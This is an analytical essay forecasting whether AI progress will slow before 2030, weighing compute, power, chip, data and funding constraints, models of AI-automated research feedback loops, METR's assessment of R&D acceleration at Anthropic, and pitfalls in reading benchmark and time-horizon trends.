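Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Developers cannot keep extending them, because newer chips and methods would overtake a very long run before it finished. For *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch divided the computing used to train each of 19 frontier models by the length of its training run to calculate what the same hardware could do in a year. This yearly capacity grew 3.2-fold a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives a date of about September 2030. The growth estimate has a 90 per cent range of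 2.3-fold to 4.3-fold, and the lowest rate delays the date to late 2032.

Latency has mattered least so far. Epoch calculated that it would cap training runs on current hardware at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations. The lower figure is 6,000 times the compute used in the Grok 4 run, and better networks could raise the cap.

Epoch's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slower path. Money, which was not one of the four constraints in the 2024 study, has since become a much larger concern.

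### Power

Estimates of AI's current power use differ widely, perhaps because they count different things. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power use of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, citing Stanford's AI Index.

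If computing grows 2.5-fold each year and chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient, power use grows 1.67-fold a year. Starting from those two estimates, AI would need 80 to 230 gigawatts by 2030, between a sixth and a half of the United States' average use of about 470 gigawatts. The world could generate this much power, but utilities would have to build much of the capacity in four years, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

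Plans for the largest computing sites suggest that their growth will slow somewhat. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its June 2026 list, xAI's Colossus 2 takes the record in July with 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and no site exceeds it until Google's Goodnight opens in October 2027 with 2 million. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, compared with about 5 million if the trend continued.

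This 15-month gap is a plateau only in the record. Total computing can still grow during it, because three other sites on the list reach about a million H100 equivalents by November 2026. Companies may also have plans that Epoch does not know about.

Local opposition could delay sites even where power is available. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, and OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have 2 million H100 equivalents by 2028. Overall, the evidence still supports Epoch's 2024 view that power could become a binding constraint around 2030, although voters and planners may matter more than generating technology.

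### Chips and memory

Buyers still want more chips than manufacturers can deliver, according to an overview that Epoch updated on 18 November. In May, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

But supply is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies the specialised AI chips known as TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips and moved to more powerful ones. The shortage raises prices and limits how fast developers can expand, but they are still expanding.

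Memory could limit progress even if chips could do enough arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch parts of the model from memory, and it sits idle while it waits. Epoch's Inference Performance Index therefore counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Memory and communication apparently improved faster than arithmetic, but this is weak evidence about whether memory manufacturers can keep expanding output.

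A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one not planned by the end of 2026 would add little capacity before 2031. Any training run in 2030 will depend on factories that already exist or are planned or under construction. Manufacturers can upgrade an existing factory in about two years, which leaves some room to respond to a shortage.

### Data

Developers may run short of data before any other input. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites projections from the 2026 AI Index that developers will exhaust high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032.

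Developers could still train on the existing text after that point, but they could no longer enlarge their collections as fast as their computing. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the best way to use more computing is to enlarge the model and its training text by about the same factor. A training run with 400 times as much computing as Grok 4's would therefore need about 20 times as much text.

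The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that synthetic data, such as text written by AI, still does not replace real data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better data and further training after that stage do help. For example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is almost 90 times smaller than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests.

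Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by having models learn from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a program can check the result, so a shortage of text is likely to slow progress more in some areas than in others. The projected dates for the shortage are too spread out to make a halt in any particular year much more likely.

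### Money

Current growth in spending cannot last long. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about $40 billion a year. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued at that rate, it alone would be spending $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, about 2 per cent of world output. Few companies could raise that much even if their products were very profitable.

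In June 2026, Epoch projected on its *AI data centers* page that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. They could do this for years if investors expect a good return, but growth would then depend much more on investors' expectations.

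Constantin reports that a Stanford panel concluded AI's economic effect does not yet show in national statistics or in companies' returns. Growth in investment therefore seems likely to slow before 2030 unless revenue catches up. By the calculation above, that alone would slow progress, but a halt would require spending to collapse or several other inputs to fail as well.

### The AI100 panel on scaling

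The panel works for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12 members who wrote the November 2026 report. They credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years but argue that it now faces problems because new high-quality data is running short and computing for frontier models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for a model to reason before it answers.

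The case for the data problem is fairly strong, since the AI Index independently found that synthetic data is not yet a full substitute for real data. The claim about cost is harder to support, because developers are increasing their spending three- or fourfold a year and evidently still think computing is worth its price, though they could be wrong. Giving models more time to reason also uses more computing, so that shift moves demand from training to use rather than removing it.

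The panel does not expect AI progress to stop. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists its 12 main conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should be as surprising as the past five if the current pace continues. Wooldridge's talk on the report, which the university announced in *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), also examined why experts in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go; today's experts could be making the same mistake.

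Stanford's other major report, the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. This is compatible with the panel's findings, because the Index describes results and the panel describes the supplies needed for one way of getting them, larger training runs. For a forecaster, the panel's report is good evidence that progress from larger runs will slow, but weak evidence that frontier capability will stop rising.

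### From less computing to later milestones

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* turns these supply problems into a forecast, using figures from mid-2025. It argues that investors will not multiply their spending a thousandfold at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will invest in steps of about tenfold and wait to see how each one pays off. The wait gets longer as the projects get bigger:

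| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

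Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, though in the same essay it also mentions eight months and calls four months plausible. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, and the longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

That delay implies average growth of about 1.55-fold a year. If investment across the industry slowed to the same rate, effective compute would grow 1.5 × 1.55 × 3 = 7-fold a year. Counting from the start of 2027, AI would reach a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute in late 2029 if all trends continue, and in mid-2030 at Epoch's slower rate. With level investment, the date moves to the second half of 2031 if algorithmic progress is independent of computing, and to 2036 if it depends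 on computing fully. The assumption about algorithms thus shifts the level-investment date by nearly five years, much more than longer lead times delay the milestone.

Spending has not yet slowed as predicted, and Epoch AI's latest estimates put its growth above 2.2-fold. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the longest delays begin at larger investments. Epoch also expected developers to keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of their chips. It lists several things that could shorten the delays, including government backing, permits obtained in advance, and tests that predict economic value well enough for investors to commit sooner.

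### Treating today's prices as fixed

Buyers and suppliers respond when a price rises. Forecasters often ignore this when they compare present supply with projected demand and conclude that progress must stop when the two meet. TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, produced between 1 and 2 million H100s in 2024. A forecaster who treated that as a fixed limit would have been badly wrong, because Broadcom's TPU shipments alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s in a single quarter of 2026.

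Electricity prices have a fairly small effect on the total cost of a large AI data centre. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year spread over five years. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.8 billion a year, so doubling the price would raise the total cost by only a tenth. Developers can therefore outbid most other users or pay for new power plants. A forecast that AI progress will stop because power becomes expensive has to assume that prices far more than double.

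However, money cannot remove every delay. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, but nobody has shown that a chip factory can open nearly as fast. A sound forecast of a shortage includes the price at which buyers would give up and the time suppliers would need to respond. A forecast that only compares today's output with projected demand can estimate when demand would exceed that output, but not when progress would halt.

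## Judging whether AI-run research lifts the limits or meets new ones

Developers who cannot buy more chips can still get more out of the ones they have if researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. AI systems already do part of that research. If they did most of it, each efficiency gain would allow more AI research on the same chips, which could bring the next gain sooner. Forecasters disagree about whether this loop would keep progress going despite a shortage of chips, power or money, or would soon reach limits of its own.

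Whether AI-run research lifts the limits or meets new ones can change a forecast by years. In the previous section, effective compute reached 1,000 times today's level in the second half of 2031 if investment stayed level and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, efficiency would rise ninefold a year instead. Effective compute would then grow 1.5 × 9 = 13.5-fold a year and reach the same milestone in August 2029. That is slightly earlier than with growing investment and research at the old pace. The calculation assumes that research stays fast while computing power grows slowly, which is the point in dispute.

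### The standard growth model

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. Ord explains how modellers adapt it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies. L is the total research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

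If AI does all the research, the labour available is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With constant computing power, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, r is above 1, and the extra labour from one gain in efficiency more than makes up for the next gain being harder to find. In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

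| r | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.5 years | 107 years | A quarter of the initial rate |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | The initial rate |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | Four times the initial rate |

When r is below 1, progress slows but never halts, because the right-hand side of the equation is always positive. When r is 1.2, A passes every finite level within 7.2 years. The power law contains no upper limit, so a forecaster who fits it to past data and finds an r above 1 can estimate how fast AI might approach a ceiling but not where the ceiling is.

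Multiplying the right-hand side by the logistic curve's damping factor, (1 − A/K), turns the explosion into an S-curve. With an r of 1.2 and a ceiling of one million, damping slows growth by only 0.1 per cent when A has risen 1,000-fold, which is too little to measure. A would reach half the ceiling less than a year and a half later. Progress could therefore look explosive for more than five years and then level off with very little warning.

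Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, because A measures how efficiently AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent, so the model may understate the loop's potential effect.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each new AI system takes time to build, and that time affects how steep the curve can become. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AI does all the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

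Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because a new model still has to be trained and tested. Speed would rise 16-fold in the first 3.75 years, then double every three months. After five years computers would be 512 times as fast as at the start. This minimum would turn the explosion into fast exponential growth, which would flatten only as it approached a ceiling. Growth could still stay faster than exponential if each round multiplied speed by more than the last.

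The floor differs between kinds of research. Ord's examples of feedback loops include AI improving the software around a model, adjusting a model's weights, making training more efficient and designing better chips. Developers can change the surrounding software quickly, while even an upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The quick loops might use up their best improvements first. Progress would then depend on the slow ones, so generation times would stop falling and might even lengthen.

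### Tasks that still need people

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest.

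His model shows how much the remaining tasks can hold research back. If L is the amount of human labour, total research capacity cannot exceed:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this model, σ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. At zero, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so more results from one task are useless without more from the others.

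Two factors determine the bound. When AI takes over a share α of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human labour. If σ is above zero, abundant AI work also partly compensates for the scarce human work. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, people's effort on the other half doubles, the abundant AI work contributes another factor of two, and capacity can reach at most 4L. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, each factor is ten and the bound is 100L.

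| Share of tasks AI can do | Bound if σ = 0 | Bound if σ = 0.5 | Bound if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2L | 4L | 6L |
| 90% | 10L | 100L | 370L |
| 99% | 100L | 10,000L | 130,000L |

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, but he allows any value from 0 to 0.83. That uncertainty matters more as AI takes over more of the work. The first and last columns differ threefold with half the tasks automated, and more than a thousandfold with 99 per cent automated.

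Research capacity reaches the bound only if AI labour is unlimited. When σ is 0.5 and AI labour is worth X human researchers, capacity is 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L), as long as there is enough AI labour to cover the automated tasks. For example, if a company has 1,000 researchers and its AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, AI labour worth 10,000 people gives it the capacity of about 11,000 researchers. Ten times as much AI labour gives it the capacity of about 55,000, and a hundred times as much gives it about 93,000. The last tenfold increase raises capacity by only two-thirds because the company is close to its bound of 100,000.

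Automating more tasks is not enough either. If the amount of AI labour is fixed, automation spreads the same labour over more work, and capacity can never exceed L + X. With fixed computing power and staff, a self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI to be fast enough both at taking over new tasks and at becoming more efficient. Slow progress on either eventually limits the gains from the other.

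### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate a rate of return for each condition. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. This return is not the same number as r in the standard model, but it exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, which is barely enough, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Other published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4, and some come from computer chess and image recognition.

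For the other condition, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that long research tasks become rarer according to a fixed mathematical rule, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people still did 10 per cent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4 per cent. With a σ of 0.5, the bound would rise from 100L to 625L. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

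This comfortable margin depends on benchmark horizons, which Naam thinks exaggerate what AI does in real research. But only a large error in the horizon trend would reverse the result by itself. Tadepalli assumes that horizons double every 131 days, and with his other central estimates, the return would fall to 1 only if the true doubling time were about 15 months.

In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose and his data describe the past. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

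The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers and omits two possible obstacles, the computing needed for experiments and for training new models. Companies increased their experimental computing and their staff at the same time, so part of the efficiency gain that Tadepalli credits to people may have come from more experiments. The return on research labour alone would then be lower than 1.07, and a feedback loop without new chips would be more likely to fade.

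### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence about the loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

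METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

The result surprised close observers. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also stresses that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. A forecaster who relied on public releases could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed since a single jump earlier in the year.

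Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the company as a whole could be speeding up much less. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

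The main estimate warrants caution because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. However, further automation could speed up research more than METR expects.

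Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals because the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepts that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the assessment.

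METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion. The finding is a reason to lower the estimated chance of a halt at Anthropic before late 2027. It is much less useful for forecasting the 2030s, when the company might need far more chips and power.

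A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. In the standard model, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.7 give an r of 0.8. With fixed computing power, progress would slow down. But if the computing power that runs the AI researchers kept growing, efficiency would eventually grow 2.5 times as fast as that computing power. A company could speed up a great deal by moving research from people to AI, and still slow down once it could not get more chips. If r is below 1, AI-run research makes progress more dependent on the supplies discussed in the previous section.

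### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would keep accelerating for long. He calls this the growth assumption and argues that its supporters have not given enough evidence for such a strong claim. He expects good ideas to become harder to find and a few slow steps to hold up the rest of the process. He also argues that very large increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in what computers can do.

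Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but they also show why this is not enough to prove that a feedback loop would fade. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over that period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, and a self-sustaining loop needs only one. Chip companies also spent much more on factories, so research alone did not produce all those gains.

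Thorstad's argument about slow steps is harder to answer. It is consistent with Tadepalli's bound, and it also applies to experiments and training runs, which Tadepalli's model omits. Until AI can do nearly all research tasks, or the slow ones can be avoided, speeding up the rest will add less and less to the overall pace of research.

Naam argues that running more AI agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. Copies of one model are likely to try similar ideas and share the same blind spots, so they may duplicate work more than a varied group of people would. In the standard model this means a low λ. If λ were 0.3, a hundred times as many agents would speed up progress only about fourfold. Better coordination between agents or training them to take different approaches could raise λ.

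These arguments give strong reasons to expect a period of fast progress to end, but little evidence about when. They are all compatible with progress at twice the historical pace. Thorstad argues against a long acceleration, while METR has measured about one year of faster progress at one company.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Someone who expects AI-run research to overcome the limits should change their mind if efficiency grows more slowly than the total research effort behind it, human and AI, since that would put the return on that effort below 1. They should also reconsider if Anthropic's pace stays near twice the old rate for another year or two while its AI does a much larger share of the research. That would suggest automation produced a single gain rather than a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

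A sceptic should change their mind if progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power and staff have stopped growing. A long chip shortage could test this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If AI began to make such contributions regularly, the bottleneck argument would be much weaker. Rapid gains on work that no program can check would also be evidence against it, because they would show that the acceleration extends beyond benchmarks.

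Both sides need better measurements of efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his two conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for all five other inputs together. His main estimate of that rate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with a small set of openly available models. AI companies could measure the same thing on their best models, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

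### Treating faster research as a higher ceiling

Forecasters often lower their probability of a halt when they learn that AI is speeding up research. This is right if a halt would come from a shortage that better algorithms can relieve, but it can be wrong if a halt would come from one of the ceilings on Ord's list, such as the limits of a type of algorithm, because faster research brings AI to a fixed ceiling sooner.

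Suppose today's methods cannot improve more than a million-fold, which is about 20 doublings. At one doubling every two years, AI would reach that ceiling in 40 years, after the end of most forecasts. In the example with a three-month floor on generation time, AI would reach it in less than eight years. On this faster path, AI would be far more capable by 2035 but would also stop improving before then, unless the AI researchers found a new method with a higher ceiling.

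Forecasters make a mistake when they estimate how fast research will go but not how far it can go before reaching a limit. Someone who expects AI to make research ten times as fast should give one probability that it will find better ways to use today's methods and another that it will find new methods without the same limits.

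## Testing whether capability measurements are levelling off

If a ceiling or a shortage were already slowing AI, forecasters would expect new models' test scores to rise more slowly. But scores can also level off while AI keeps improving, because a test has too few hard questions, and noisy scores can hide a real slowdown. The shape of the trend also depends on the scale used for the scores.

### One course of progress on several scales

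A chess program's Elo rating can rise linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially because, as Ord explains, the rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the odds equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, and ignore draws:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score per game |
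|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The expected score in the last column flattens even though the rating keeps rising by the same amount each year, so someone who saw only that column could easily mistake steady progress for a halt. Most AI benchmarks can mislead in the same way because they report the percentage of tasks a model gets right.

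Time horizons can mislead in the opposite direction. Ord compares them with mean time between failures, an engineering measure that goes to infinity if a machine stops failing. Suppose an AI system has a fixed chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake. If that chance is 90 per cent, its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 6.6 hours. At 99 per cent the horizon is 69 hours, at 99.9 per cent 693 hours, and at 100 per cent infinite. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

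*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes an unofficial measure that defines a model's horizon as the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. On this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's own measure over the same period. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell about as gradually with task length as people's did, so the two curves crossed only at an enormous length. A follow-up discussion gives the result in its title, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That is about 840,000 years, which is not a credible forecast of what Claude can do.

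### Saturated tests

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores have reached a practical ceiling and are no longer statistically distinguishable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which reuses their method, gives the saturation index as exp(−R²), where R is a normalised measure of how far apart the top five scores are. An R of 0.3 gives an index of 0.91, which is in the highest of the study's five bands. An R of 1 gives 0.37, in the middle band, and an R of 2.2 gives less than 0.01, in the lowest.

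A saturated benchmark is no evidence that AI progress has halted, because the saturation formula compares models with each other and does not compare this year's best model with last year's. Several of the possible causes of saturation that Akhtar and colleagues considered also concern the test itself, such as whether its questions are only in English or follow a template.

Suppose one model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 98. If these scores reflect their true abilities, the second model makes half as many mistakes. But the standard error of the difference is 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. Telling the models apart with reasonable confidence would take about 600 questions. If the answer key were wrong on a few questions, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

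Epoch AI's *GLM-5*, an undated page about a Chinese model released in February 2026, lists the best scores of any model on several tests. They are 99 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which are both sets of visual puzzles, and 95 per cent on the reasoning test SimpleBench. No future model can gain more than five points on any of these tests, so their charts will be nearly flat whether or not AI improves. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 can still rise, because it measures how much money models make running a simulated vending machine business.

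A forecaster can sometimes keep using a saturated test by requiring a higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours, and some observers worried that it had broken METR's graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at 50 per cent, and that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80 or 95 per cent. Naam puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours.

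Adding longer tasks also helps, but it is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Let A be a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential curve that it follows at the start. Then A = E/(1 + E/K), which rearranges to:

1 − A/E = A/K

The left side is the proportion by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential, and the right side is the share of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. A logistic curve at 5 per cent of its ceiling is therefore only 5 per cent below the exponential, and its growth rate has also fallen by 5 per cent. The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months.

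| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Doubling time at the current rate | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 20% | 20% | 5 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | None |

Measurements of time horizons are too noisy to reveal the early shortfalls. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If an exponential trend had predicted 12 hours, a logistic curve at its inflection point would have given 6, which is inside that interval. Measuring a single model may therefore fail to reveal that progress is levelling off, even when the curve is halfway to its ceiling.

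Combining many models averages out some of the error, but not the errors they share. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that its results became more sensitive to analytical choices as models approached the limit of its tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier models. The largest reduction is as big as the gap between a logistic curve at a fifth of its ceiling and the exponential trend it initially followed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the general point in its title.

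### The sigmoid paper of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data supported levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which implies exponential growth, and found a doubling time of seven months. It had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

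Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the same horizons and estimated its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon and their S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself. For the S-curve, a 10 per cent error on a 160-minute horizon gives a squared error of 16² = 256, while predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon gives only 4² = 16, even though the prediction is twice the true value. The S-curve therefore follows the last few models closely and can be badly wrong about the early ones. Recent horizons rose in roughly a straight line, and an S-curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so this way of fitting tends to put the inflection point near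 the end of the data.

The paper's second model separates a language model's basic ability from its ability to reason step by step before answering, which developers began to train for with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the horizon, b is basic ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for models that do not reason. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep total growth fast after basic ability levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then at a falling percentage rate as one component after another flattens, and finally levels off. They estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

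The horizon in this model must level off eventually because b and r both have ceilings. The data affect only when it levels off and how high it gets. Suppose γ₂ is 10, basic ability is at 90 per cent of its maximum and reasoning is at 50 per cent. The product b × (1 + γ₂ × r) is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and it can never exceed 1 × 11 = 11, so the horizon can only about double again. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning.

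They list other weaknesses too. They tested their curves on the same 15 AI models they had fitted them to, and the curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's line. They also had little evidence that the components multiply, and AI has more than two components. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile.

### What later models scored

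A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the single curve's inflection point and had a horizon of about three hours, by Lee's figures, so the curve's ceiling should have been below roughly six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which is above that ceiling. But its confidence interval extended down to 5 hours, so this one result did not strictly rule the curve out.

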